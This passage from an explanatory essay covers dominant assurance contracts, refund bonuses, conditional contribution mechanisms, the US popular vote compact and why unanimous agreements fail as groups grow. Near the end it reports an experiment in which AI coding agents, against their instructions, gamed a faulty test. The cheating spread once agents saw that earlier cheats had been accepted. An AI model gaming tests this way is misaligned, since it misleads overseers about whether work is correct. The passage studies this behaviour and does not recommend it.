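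If the entrepreneur can exclude non-payers, for example by keeping them off a bridge, accepting the contract is again a dominant strategy at any threshold. An agent that rejects the contract gets nothing, regardless of what the others do, while one that accepts gets either the bonus or use of the bridge at a price below its value to that agent.

### When nobody knows what the good is worth to the others

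In 1954 Paul Samuelson argued that no decentralised pricing system could determine how much of a public good to supply, since each person gains by understating how much they want it. In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to that conclusion. However, the proof with ten identical agents does not answer Samuelson's argument, because the entrepreneur in it already knows what the good is worth to everyone, and the incentive to understate returns when those values are private.

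Tabarrok's 1998 paper covers this case too. Each agent knows its own value *V* and only the distribution from which the others' values come. Let *q* be the probability that the contract succeeds if the agent accepts. Accepting rather than rejecting then changes its expected payoff by

*V* × Pr(exactly *K* − 1 others accept) − *S* × *q* + *F* × (1 − *q*).

The agent's own value matters only in the first term, which covers the case where the agent is *pivotal*, meaning its decision determines whether the group gets the good. Agents with high values therefore accept and those with low values reject, and the price, bonus and threshold together set the cutoff.

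Tabarrok solves an example in which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and production costs nothing. The entrepreneur makes the most money by setting the acceptance threshold at about half the agents. Agents accept if their value is above 0.5, and the contract succeeds half the time. With 101 agents, a threshold of 51 and a price of 0.5, the bonus has to be about 0.5 rather than a token sum, and the entrepreneur pays it in the half of attempts that fail.

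### Why large groups yield so little money

The expected profit in this example, before any production cost, is the cutoff value times the threshold times the probability that exactly *K* agents accept. Tabarrok explains that this probability matters because, when exactly *K* agents accept, each of them is pivotal and so has to pay to get the good, as in an ordinary private purchase.

He then states that the profit is proportional to *N*/2, so that a group four times as large would yield four times as much. His own formula implies that it would yield only twice as much. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a threshold of *N*/2, the first two factors multiply to *N*/4, which grows in proportion to the group. But the probability that exactly half the agents accept falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, just as getting exactly 200 heads in 400 coin tosses is less likely than getting exactly 50 in 100. The profit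 is therefore about 0.2 × √*N*.

| Agents (*N*) | Chance that exactly half accept | Expected profit before production costs | Average total value of the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 2 | 50 |
| 400 | 4% | 4 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 20 | 5,000 |

With 101 agents, a successful contract has on average about 54 or 55 signers and brings in roughly 27. A failed one has 46 or 47 signers and costs the entrepreneur roughly 23 in bonuses. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the entrepreneur's average profit before paying for the good is about 2. Since the entrepreneur has to produce the good in only half the attempts, these terms could cover a good costing up to about 4, although the good is worth 50 to the group.

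The square-root result depends on agents' values possibly being as low as zero. If the entrepreneur knew that every agent valued the good at 1 or more, it could charge just under 1, require everyone to accept, and collect almost *N*. If it could exclude non-payers, it could charge 0.5 and expect to sell to half the group, for a revenue of *N*/4. With a hundred agents, that is 25 instead of 2.

Knowing values more precisely helps in the same way. Tabarrok's second example has a hundred agents whose values form a narrow bell curve around 0.5. The best threshold is then all hundred, with a cutoff of 0.243. His numbers fit a standard deviation of one twelfth, which makes the expected profit about 22. He puts the chance of success above 99 percent. Each agent's chance of accepting is that high, but the chance that all hundred accept is nearer 90 percent. Even so, the entrepreneur expects to earn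 about eleven times as much as when values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, although the average value is the same.

### Signing in the hope of failure

A refund bonus also attracts agents that value the good at less than its price. Suppose the good is worth only 70 to each of the ten agents and the price is still 80. Each would lose 10 if the contract succeeded and gain 5 if it failed. In equilibrium, nine accept and one stays out to keep the contract from taking effect, so the sponsor pays 45 in bonuses and the good is not provided. Tabarrok proves that *K* − 1 agents accept when the price exceeds the value. The entrepreneur in his model avoids this outcome by never setting such a price, which is easy only for someone who knows the value.

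*Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information* (An, Li and Liu, 2017) shows that a refund bonus can guarantee failure if the minimum pledge that earns it is badly chosen. In its example, two players can share the cost of a good that costs 1, and each privately values the good at between 0 and 1. A player who pledges at least 0.4 receives a bonus of 0.4 if the project fails. In equilibrium both pledge exactly 0.4, whatever the good is worth to them, so the project always fails and the sponsor pays 0.8 in bonuses. If the minimum and the bonus are both 0.5, two qualifying pledges cover the cost, and the project succeeds half the time, compared with two times in nine without any bonus.

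They also study large groups in which every member must accept a fixed price *S*. As the group grows, with the price held constant, the chance of success approaches *F*/(*S* + *F*). A large group will include agents that have almost no use for the good, and they must accept too. Such an agent receives the bonus *F* if the contract fails and pays *S* if it succeeds, so it breaks even when the chance of success is *F*/(*S* + *F*). If success were less likely than that, more agents would accept for the sake of the bonus, which would push the chance back up.

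Under the formula, a bonus equal to the price gives a 50 percent chance of success, and the sponsor has to offer nine times the price to reach 90 percent. A bonus of one sixteenth of the price, as in the example with 80 and 5, is enough when everyone is known to value the good above its price, but it gives only about a 6 percent chance when the group is large and some members hardly want the good.

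### Who pays for the bonus

The sponsor in the ten-person example breaks even at a price of 80 if the contract succeeds and can lose 45 if one person refuses, so nobody would offer that contract for profit. At a price of 82, the sponsor earns 20 from a success, and the contract must succeed about 69 percent of the time to cover failures in which nine people collect the bonus.

Someone other than the entrepreneur can fund the bonuses. Li and colleagues compare the bonus fund to a challenge grant, in which a patron sets money aside to encourage other donors. A government could treat the fund as a subsidy, paid only if private donors come forward and the appeal still fails. Gitcoin's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* describes a version on a shared ledger, where a smart contract holds the pledges and the bonus pool comes from sponsors or a project's treasury.

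Paying refund bonuses from a fixed pool limits the sponsor's loss, but each pledger's share shrinks as the group grows. In *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, Bob wants ten villagers to pay for a road and puts up $20 of his own. If anyone refuses, those who pledged get their money back and divide the $20 equally, so Bob can never lose more than $20. Pledging costs each villager $1 in time and trouble. If nine of the ten pledge, each receives $2.22, which covers that cost. With more than 21 villagers, a single refusal would leave each pledger with a bonus of less than $1.

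The organiser must also be able to commit to its terms. Tabarrok assumes an enforceable contract and points out that lotteries pay their prizes after they have sold the tickets. If an organiser could change the target or lose the bonus fund before the deadline, pledgers would have no more assurance than they had without the contract. A well-funded bonus may also give some evidence that the organiser expects support, because bonuses are riskier to offer for projects that few people want. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, suggest testing this signal in field experiments.

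### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Most experiments let people choose how much to pledge, which calls for a different bonus. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) makes the bonus a percentage of the pledge. If the total is well short of the target, anyone can get a larger bonus by pledging more, so competition for bonuses raises the total to the target. The percentage must not be too high. In the ten-person example, the group gains 200 from the good, or 25 percent of its cost. With pledges of 80 and a rate of 20 percent, each person gets 20 if the good is funded and at most 16 if it isn't. At a rate of 50 percent, each person would get about 40 if the total fell just short of the target, so everyone would prefer that to success.

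Cason and Zubrickas (2017) ran the first experiment on this scheme in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*. They state the same limit, that if the bonus pool does not exceed the net value of the good, contributors fund the good in equilibrium and nobody receives a bonus. Participants made a single simultaneous decision, and the experiment varied the information they had, the bonus size and the group size. Tabarrok cites the experiment as evidence that bonuses increase the provision of public goods, while Li and colleagues find no strong support in it for bonuses in general.

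The 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues gives clearer results. They put 280 students at Purdue University into groups of ten. Each student was privately told what a project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100. The group then had two minutes to raise 300. Students could pledge as often as they liked and saw every pledge as it came in, but could not withdraw a pledge. Two projects with different bonus rules were open at the same time.

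| Rule | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Average bonus cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% bonus on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both bonus rules did better than the plain refund, with no statistically significant difference between the two bonus rules. When a project failed, about 22 percent of the students had given it nothing under the plain refund, compared with about 8 percent under either bonus. This fits the theory that bonuses eliminate the equilibria where hardly anyone pledges.

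When the bonus applied to all pledges, campaigns failed instead because students waited for one another and some waited too long. In 94 percent of those campaigns, the total came close enough to the target for one student to profit from closing the gap alone, compared with 65 percent under the plain refund. But the median campaign reached that point with only ten seconds left. Restricting the bonus to pledges made in the first minute moved the median 52 seconds earlier.

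Cason and colleagues calculate what an organiser would earn if the target of 300 included a markup of about 10 percent over cost. It would earn 15.4 per project with refunds only, 3.1 with bonuses on all pledges and 16.4 with early bonuses. The difference between early bonuses and refunds only is well within the margin of error. At a markup of 20 percent, the organiser would earn 31.8 with early bonuses and 25.4 with refunds only, and bonuses on all pledges would still earn it less than refunds only. An organiser with its own money at stake might reasonably decline to offer a bonus.

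Every project in this experiment was worth more to its group than the target of 300, with total values averaging 600 and never falling below 469. Because the students could not lead a sponsor into paying for a project that nobody wanted, the results provide little evidence about the bonus-seeking that An and colleagues analyse.

Li and colleagues tested harder cases, in which groups of five to seven students could fund up to six units of a public good, each costing 10 per member. The first unit was worth 20 to the average student and the sixth only 10, so the last units were worth little more than they cost. If a unit was the first to fall short of its funding target, each student who had pledged at least a set amount towards it received that amount as a fixed refund bonus, which Li and colleagues call an assurance payment. With a payment of 14 on the first three units, groups funded the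 first unit 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent without payments. The rates were 77 and 53 percent for the second unit, and 45 and 13 percent for the third.

The students also often pledged the same amount as the payment. When it was 10, 47 percent of all pledges were exactly 10, and when it was 14, 35 percent were 14. Without a payment, the most common pledge was 10, an equal share of the cost, but only 17 percent of pledges matched it. Giving contributors a number to settle on may matter as much as the incentive, since they need one when they cannot talk to each other.

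The sponsor did worse with assurance payments than without them. Li and colleagues set the largest possible combined gain for the group and the sponsor at 100. Without assurance payments, they gained 44, of which the sponsor received 5. The best scheme, a payment of 14 on the first three units, raised the total to 63 but left the sponsor with 1. The other four schemes also raised the total, but the sponsor lost between 6 and 17. Li and colleagues recommend a medium payment for goods worth well above their cost and none for marginal ones.

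There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Li, Liu and Swallow (2017), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, tested assurance payments in a pilot appeal for money to delay the harvest of a ten-acre hayfield so that bobolinks, a grassland songbird, could nest there. The sample was small, and the only significant result was that a high minimum pledge or too large a payment can reduce participation or the amount given. The researchers also anticipated that donors might wonder why a charity would offer to pay them if its project failed.

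### What changes when agents make the pledges

Software agents should find some of this easier than students do. An agent can calculate that pledging is the dominant strategy, and it need not distrust an unfamiliar offer. It can also pledge as soon as a campaign opens, although agents told to get the best deal may wait until the last second, as the students did.

The larger gain would come from better estimates of what others want. An agent that handles a company's computing jobs knows fairly precisely what a faster shared service is worth to it, and an organiser with usage records could estimate the same figure for every member. In Tabarrok's two examples with a hundred agents, narrowing the spread of values raised the expected profit from 2 to 22. But Samuelson's objection still applies, because users who know that the organiser will set the price from their records have a reason to look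 less interested than they are.

Agents can also search for contracts likely to fail and pledge to them for the bonus. In the ten-person example, an agent with no use for the good expects to profit from pledging whenever it puts the chance of success below 5 in 85, or about 6 percent. A person is unlikely to lock up 80 for a chance to earn 5, but an agent could watch thousands of open contracts and pledge wherever it judged failure likely enough. An owner who can enter many agents under different names could collect many bonuses from one failure.

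Escrow makes it risky to pledge only for the bonus. If enough bonus-seekers pledge to the same contract, it succeeds, and each pays 80 for something it does not want. This risk exists only if the contract can collect. In the rate-limited service, an agent that could break its pledge unnoticed would receive the bonus after a failure and lose nothing after a success, so a sponsor should require a deposit before offering a bonus for such a pledge.

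## Agents that set different conditions

The Thursday text gives all ten agents the same condition, but their owners may want different ones. Suppose a contributed unit is worth *r* to a particular agent, where *r* may differ from 0.3. If *k* agents contribute, including this one, it nets *rk* − 1, so it avoids a loss only when there are at least 1/*r* contributors. With *r* = 0.3 it needs three others to contribute, with *r* = 0.5 it needs one, and with *r* = 0.1 it needs all nine. A cautious owner might require more contributors than this minimum.

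Each agent can then submit its own threshold *t*, in the form "I will contribute if at least *t* others do". The Thursday text amounts to a threshold of 9 for everyone, and a threshold of 0 is an unconditional promise.

### Ten agents with ten thresholds

Suppose ten agents have thresholds from 0 to 9, one each, and each agent waits until the number of others who have contributed reaches its threshold. The agent with threshold 0 contributes first, then the agent with threshold 1, then the agent with threshold 2, and after ten steps everyone has contributed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this model in 1978 to explain why two nearly identical crowds can behave differently. If a hundred people have thresholds from 0 to 99 for joining a riot, one each, all of them end up rioting. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots.

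The ten agents are just as fragile. If the threshold of 1 rises to 2, the first agent contributes and nobody follows, because every other agent is waiting for at least two contributors. Yet all ten conditions would hold if all ten contributed, since each agent would have nine partners. Agents that join one at a time never reach full contribution, but they can under an activation rule applied to all the thresholds together.

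*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) gives the size of the largest consistent group as the largest number *k* for which at least *k* agents have thresholds below *k*. The thresholds must be below *k* because each member of a group of *k* has *k* − 1 partners. In the example, all ten thresholds are below 10, so the group has ten members.

If the agent with threshold 0 is replaced by one that never contributes, the agent with threshold 9 drops out, since it can have at most eight partners. The agent with threshold 8 then has only seven partners and drops out too. The others follow in descending order of threshold until only the two agents with threshold 2 are left. Each has just one partner, so both drop out. If the other nine agents all had a threshold of 5 instead, each would have eight partners and all nine would still contribute.

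| Thresholds of the ten agents | Contributors if agents join one at a time | Largest consistent group |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Never, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Never, then 5 for each of the other nine | 0 | 9 |

Low thresholds keep a group contributing when one agent defects, but they also give agents a reason to defect. Suppose each unit is again worth 0.3 to everyone and all ten agents have a threshold of 5. All ten contribute and get 2. An agent that switches to "never" gets 2.7, because the other nine still contribute. Up to four agents can do this before the remaining six have only the five partners they each require. Each contributor then nets 0.8 and each defector 1.8. If all ten agents have a threshold of 9, a single defection stops everyone else from contributing, so the defector gains nothing.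 An agent that would accept three partners therefore has a reason to demand nine, and the thresholds that agents submit may be poor evidence of what they would accept.

### Promising amounts

Agents may also differ in how much they will contribute. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, by Jobst Heitzig, describes a mechanism that handles both thresholds and amounts. Each agent submits a *conditional commitment function*, which sets the most it will contribute for each combination of the others' contributions. The largest combination in which no agent exceeds its limit becomes binding. When agents set only thresholds, this is the largest consistent group. It always exists because extra contributors never violate a condition of the form "at least *t*", so the union of any two consistent groups is also consistent.

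Heitzig also considers selecting the smallest pattern of contributions that honours every promise. Two agents that each promise one unit in return for one unit would then owe nothing, since zero contributions honour both promises. Contributions could start only if some agent made an unconditional promise, and that agent would do better to withdraw it. In every equilibrium with step-shaped promises, this rule produces no contributions.

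A commitment function can rise in steps or smoothly. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with both. Country A passes a law to cut one gigaton of carbon for every two gigatons cut worldwide, up to ten a year. Countries B, C and D each promise to cut eight gigatons if the world total reaches 30. The largest cuts consistent with all four commitments are ten gigatons from A and eight from each of the others, 34 in all, and these become binding without a treaty. If D repealed its law, the total could not exceed 26, so B and C would owe nothing. A would owe nothing either, because it promised only half of the world total and would now be the only country cutting.

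### Which outcomes are stable

Heitzig's first theorem is that a pattern of contributions can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium if and only if every agent gets at least as much from it as from no agreement. To support such a pattern, each agent promises its own part if all the others do at least theirs, and nothing otherwise. An agent that changes its promise alone can either raise its own contribution or make everyone else's fall to zero, and it gains from neither. Conversely, if a pattern gives an agent less than it would get without an agreement, that agent does better by promising nothing, so the pattern cannot be an equilibrium outcome.

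The test rules out few outcomes. If each of the ten agents contributes either a full unit or nothing, 849 of the 1,024 possible outcomes pass. They are the outcome in which no agent contributes and every outcome with at least four contributors.

The second theorem covers strong equilibria, in which no group of agents can all gain by changing their strategies together. The outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the contribution patterns in the *core*. A pattern is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by choosing its own contributions while everyone outside the group contributes nothing.

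If some group could do better on its own, its members can promise to carry out that better plan together, and any contributions from outsiders only add to their gain. The original pattern was therefore not a strong equilibrium. If a pattern is in the core, every agent can promise to support it on condition that the others do. A group that then changes its promises can still meet the outsiders' conditions only if its members contribute at least as much as before. If they all gained from that, the outsiders would lose nothing, so the original pattern would not have been Pareto optimal. If the group fails to meet the outsiders' conditions, the outsiders contribute nothing, and by the definition of the core the group cannot make all its members better off.

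In the ten-agent game, this leaves 176 of the 849 patterns, those with at least seven contributors. With six contributors, all ten agents would gain by agreeing to contribute, since even the four free riders' payoffs would rise from 1.8 to 2. With seven contributors, the three free riders already get 2.1 each and would refuse. Because the seven contributors also cannot improve on their 1.1 each by themselves, a strong equilibrium can include three free riders.

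The core can also be empty, and then there is no strong equilibrium. Heitzig proves that the core is not empty in a class of games that includes the ten-agent game.

The core does not always contain the outcome with the highest total gain. Heitzig's example has three countries that differ in how much they suffer from climate change and how cheaply they can cut emissions. Total welfare is highest when they cut 9, 4.5 and 6.75 units, a plan Heitzig places outside the core. The example's numbers also rule out supporting this plan with an ordinary Nash equilibrium, although Heitzig writes that one could support it. The first country, which has the cheapest cuts and the least to gain from them, would have a welfare of 0, compared with 5.5 if each country acted alone, so by the first theorem it would refuse.

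### Finding a stable outcome by trial and error

Heitzig proposes a learning rule that lets the agents reach one of these outcomes without negotiating. They all start by promising nothing, then take turns. On its turn, an agent looks at what the others' promises make possible, picks the pattern it likes best, and replaces its own promise. In the most generous version, it offers to contribute as much as it can without falling below its payoff in that pattern. Heitzig proves that if every agent does this once, in any order, the outcome is in the core.

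In the ten-agent game, the first agent has no earlier promises to respond to. It can promise three sevenths of a unit for every unit the others contribute, up to its limit of one, without ever ending up below 0. The second and third agents would lose by contributing in response, so they contribute nothing for now and make the same promise. The fourth agent gains by contributing a third of a unit. The first three agents' promises then raise one another's contributions to a full unit each, leaving the fourth agent with a net gain of 0.67 and the first three with 0.

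After all ten agents have moved, the group contributes about 8.1 units, for a total gain of 16.3 out of a possible 20. The first seven agents each contribute a full unit and net 1.44, while the tenth contributes 0.15 and nets 2.30.

Heitzig concedes that an agent early in the order would have done better to offer less, and a shrewd agent would foresee this. Heitzig therefore also studies agents that offer a random amount less than the generous promise. Nearly all of 100 simulated runs of the three-country game came close to the core within 30 rounds. Heitzig writes in the introduction that simple learning dynamics converge to the core, but for these less generous agents, Heitzig proves only that if the process settles down, it almost surely does so in the core. It is still a conjecture that the process settles down.

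### Two statements from each agent

In Jörg Oechssler's 2026 mechanism, each agent submits only two statements instead of a whole function. Each statement has the form "I will contribute *x* if the others contribute at least *y* in total". *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) presents an earlier version for linear public goods. The 2026 version also covers stag hunts and agreements over several kinds of action at once. In each round, the mechanism finds the combinations of actions that match at least one statement from every agent and picks one at random. If there are none, the default outcome applies.

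A group can get stuck if each agent can make only one statement. Suppose each of ten agents has promised half a unit if the others contribute at least 4.5. Each contributes half a unit and nets 1. All would prefer to contribute a full unit and net 2, but an agent that wants to propose this must replace its promise with "one unit if the others contribute nine". If it does so alone, no pattern of contributions satisfies all ten statements and everyone drops to 0, so no agent makes the proposal.

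A second statement lets an agent keep its old promise and add the new one. If all ten add it in the same round, both patterns are possible, and the mechanism may pick the better one. It then rewrites each agent's two statements to match the outcome, so full contribution becomes the new status quo. The agents see only the rewritten statements and can change their own before the next round.

Oechssler proves that this process can settle only on Pareto optimal outcomes. The proof assumes that the agents play repeatedly and expect one another to stand by the rewritten statements. It also assumes that they submit only statements that satisfy two requirements:

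- The statement must leave the agent no worse off if the others stand by theirs.
- It must be *unexploitable*, meaning that nothing the others could submit would commit the agent to an outcome worse than the present one. A fall to the default does not count as exploitation.

Once the group has improved on the default, no agent that benefits will undo the improvement, because withdrawing would return everyone to the default. If a still better pattern exists, all the agents might happen to propose it in the same round, and once the mechanism selects it, the group cannot go back. The agents do not need to know what the others want, and some may not care at all about the others' contributions.

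The theorem gives no time limit, and the wait could be long. If each of ten agents had an even chance of adding the right second statement in a given round, all ten would do so together about once in 1,024 rounds. With a one-in-ten chance, they would do so about once in ten billion rounds. Oechssler acknowledges that the process may be slow and suggests always picking the pattern with the largest total contribution when there is only one kind of action.

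If one agent here demands more than the others will give, the whole group falls back to the default. Heitzig's rule would instead set that agent's contribution to zero and keep whatever contributions the others still support.

### Tests with students

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports the first laboratory test of a threshold mechanism. The test originally appeared in a 2015 paper by Reischmann. In Heidelberg, 195 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each participant had 10 points per round to keep or contribute, and each contribution paid 6 points to every member who valued the good. In groups using the mechanism, participants either stated how many others had to contribute before they would, or refused to contribute. The computer then selected the largest set of contributors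 whose conditions were all met. In the other groups, each participant decided whether to contribute without setting a condition.

| What participants knew | Conditional mechanism | Ordinary voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone valued the good equally | 93% | 60% |
| Only their own value | 81% | 53% |

The table gives contribution rates over the last ten rounds. For the second row, each participant had a 20 percent chance of getting nothing from the good, and the rates cover only those who benefited. Contributions started at similar levels under both mechanisms. They then declined in the ordinary groups, as they usually do in such experiments, but held up in the conditional ones.

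However, when participants knew only their own value, cooperation under the conditional mechanism broke down in the final rounds, more sharply than in the ordinary groups. Reischmann attributes this partly to people who tried to free-ride on an agreement that required their participation. With high thresholds, one such attempt can reduce everyone's contribution to zero.

The theory of unexploitable messages predicted group outcomes better than individual behavior. Of the 20 groups with the conditional mechanism, 14 settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were Pareto optimal, with at most one free rider among those who valued the good. Only about half of the individual messages were unexploitable, and the share hardly rose with practice. The participants seem to have reached the predicted outcomes without following the theory's reasoning.

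In the Istanbul experiment by Gürdal and colleagues, people could not state a condition of their own. Each group faced one fixed agreement, to contribute either all 20 points or only 10. When the 10-point agreement failed, those who had refused it contributed above their group's average in 44 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for those who had accepted. When the 20-point agreement failed, the pattern reversed, with 19 percent for those who had refused and 29 percent for those who had accepted. Gürdal and colleagues suspect that some students refused the smaller agreement to signal that the group could do better. Under Oechssler's mechanism, those students could have accepted 10 points and offered 20 in the same message.

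Every Istanbul group played with an agreement, so the experiment cannot measure how much the agreement itself raised contributions. Reischmann's comparison with ordinary groups is better evidence of this effect, though it used groups of five. Oechssler mentions a later test with groups of up to 15.

Oechssler and Georg Weizsäcker also ran a small trial outside the laboratory, a fundraiser for Ukraine in which people promised to give *X* euros if at least *X* people promised at least that much. Someone who pledged 50 euros would pay only if at least 50 people pledged 50 euros or more. The fundraiser raised more than 60,000 euros, but there was no comparable appeal for unconditional gifts, so nobody can tell how much the condition helped.

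### Learning agents in a climate negotiation

Heitzig and colleagues entered the mechanism in a 2023 competition, AI4ClimateCooperation, in which simulated countries negotiated over climate policy. The organisers supplied the agents, neural networks that learned by trial and error from their payoffs. In each five-year period, every country submitted several offers at once. A country might promise to cut its emissions by 20 percent if the world average cut reached 30 percent, and by 40 percent if the average reached 40 percent.

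The agents first played a game with two countries and one decision, where the best joint outcome was for both to cut emissions by 60 percent. The countries could secure this outcome by each promising a 60 percent cut if the average cut was 60 percent. Their joint payoff would then be 1.496, compared with 1.442 without negotiation. The agents reached about 1.47, gaining roughly half of the possible improvement, and did not find a strong equilibrium.

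Heitzig and colleagues suspect the learning method. While one agent is learning, the others are changing too, and a better offer brings a benefit only after they have learned to accept it. The rule that selects the largest pattern also caused difficulty. While experimenting, agents sometimes agreed to cuts so deep that both would have preferred smaller ones. Adding a more modest offer then changed nothing, because the mechanism still chose the larger pattern, and removing the larger offer first would have cancelled the agreement. To reach smaller cuts, an agent had to add the modest offer, see no benefit, and then withdraw the larger one.

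Letting agents rank their offers helped somewhat when there were few players, but the results were inconclusive in the competition's full model of the climate and economy. These agents had to learn how the mechanism worked by experimenting, whereas a language model can read a description of the rules. Today's agents may therefore have less difficulty, but the problem of starting from an excessive agreement comes from the rule itself.

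### A compact among US states

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which inspired Heitzig's mechanism, is a large-scale, real-world example. A US president needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and most states give all of theirs to the winner of the state's own vote. Members of the compact promise to give theirs to the winner of the national popular vote instead. According to Vermont Statutes Online's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote*, this promise takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted the agreement "in substantially the same form".

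All the members therefore share one threshold, measured in electoral votes instead of states. The condition is commitment-based because it depends on which states have passed the law, not on what they later do. California and New York have both enacted it, but for now they award their electors as before. The agents who had to contribute at each step stalled, but states can keep joining one at a time because an early member gives up nothing until enough others have joined. The compact also does not need unanimity, since 270 electoral votes decide the election whatever the remaining states do.

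The compact has not yet taken effect. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). National Popular Vote (2026), which campaigns for the compact, counts 18 member states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the threshold. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won full control of the state governments of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona, which together have 61 electoral votes. Rakich (2026), in *PA, other states could make the Electoral College irrelevant*, sees a realistic path for the compact to take effect in time for the 2028 election.

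If no other state joins, the compact needs Pennsylvania (19 votes), Michigan (15) and two of the other three states to reach 270. Pennsylvania and Michigan are therefore both pivotal, but they have little room to bargain over terms because every state must enact substantially the same text.

Under the text enacted by the Washington State Legislature, the compact also applies to an election only if it is in effect on 20 July of that year in states that together hold a majority of the electoral votes. Members may withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term does not take effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. The term ends on 20 January, so from 20 July members can no longer withdraw from the compact for that election. If all five states joined, the compact would have 283 votes, and any member with at least 14 could still bring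 it below the threshold by withdrawing before 20 July.

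## Why unanimity gets harder as the group grows

The compact can take effect without most of the states that have yet to join, but the Thursday text needs every signature. As a group grows, an agreement that depends on every member becomes more likely to fail, because it is more likely that some member will malfunction, hide what cooperation is worth to it, or demand payment for signing.

### One fault is enough

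Suppose every agent decides to sign, but each fails to submit a valid signature with probability *e*, perhaps because it crashes or its credentials have expired. If the failures are independent, all *n* agents sign with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Agents (*n*) | All sign, 1% error rate | All sign, 0.1% error rate | Highest error rate for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 0.1% |
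| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.01% |

To have the same chance of unanimity, a group ten times as large needs agents with about a tenth the error rate. Allowing a few absences makes a contract much more likely to take effect. If each agent has an error rate of 1 percent, a contract among a hundred agents that needs only 95 signatures takes effect 99.95 percent of the time.

Agents built on the same model may not fail independently. If a hundred copies of one program misread a clause 1 percent of the time, and always together, all hundred sign in 99 percent of attempts, compared with 37 percent if they failed independently. Correlation can also make unanimity less likely. If a hundred agents try to sign but the registry can process only 99 signatures before the deadline, each agent fails 1 percent of the time on average, but the group never reaches unanimity. If *n* agents have an average error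 rate of *e*, the chance of unanimity can lie anywhere between 1 − *ne* (or 0, if that is negative) and 1 − *e*.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help when agents all succeed or fail together. The hundred identical copies would reach 95 signatures 99 percent of the time, just as often as they would reach 100.

### When one failure causes others

One agent's misconduct can also lead others to follow. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code could not pass. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the faulty test and to report a task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of these agents, 7 percent cheated when working alone, and 94 percent cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had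 accepted the work.

If ten agents each cheat 7 percent of the time, independently, all ten stay honest in 48 percent of attempts, and at least eight stay honest in 97 percent. Suppose instead that they work in two rounds and see each other's accepted work in between. Somebody cheats in the first round in 52 percent of cases, and when that happens, a copying rate of 94 percent leaves almost no chance that eight agents are still honest after the second. Copying hardly affects a contract that requires unanimity, because the first cheat has already broken it. But it removes most of the advantage of a contract that tolerates two cheats, and it makes a second attempt less likely to succeed than the first.

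Group size alone did not make agents cheat. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Vaid then planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

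Shared instructions can produce the first cheat. Of 68 lone agents told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated without seeing another agent cheat. The choice of model also matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

If a group's public tally counts an unpaid contribution as paid, the other agents can see that not paying works, which could lead more of them to default. Vaid's experiments found a similar problem with cheating on a test, though that is not the same as breaking a pledge. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 percent of agents still cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent when it had. Verifying contributions before recording them would therefore be safer, but recording defaults correctly may not be enough. When an AI reviewer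 had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one still copied it.

### Members who hide what cooperation is worth to them

Even agents that never malfunction may fail to agree if each knows only its own stake. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each agent privately knows what a yes is worth to it, which may be negative, and the agents' values are independent. They prove that, under mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of agents grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient decision.

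Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain the incentives behind this kind of result. A group could compensate those who lose from a change by taxing those who gain. The gainers then have a reason to understate their gains, and the losers to exaggerate their losses. The only reason to report honestly is that a lie might block a change the liar wants, and in a large group one report hardly affects the decision.

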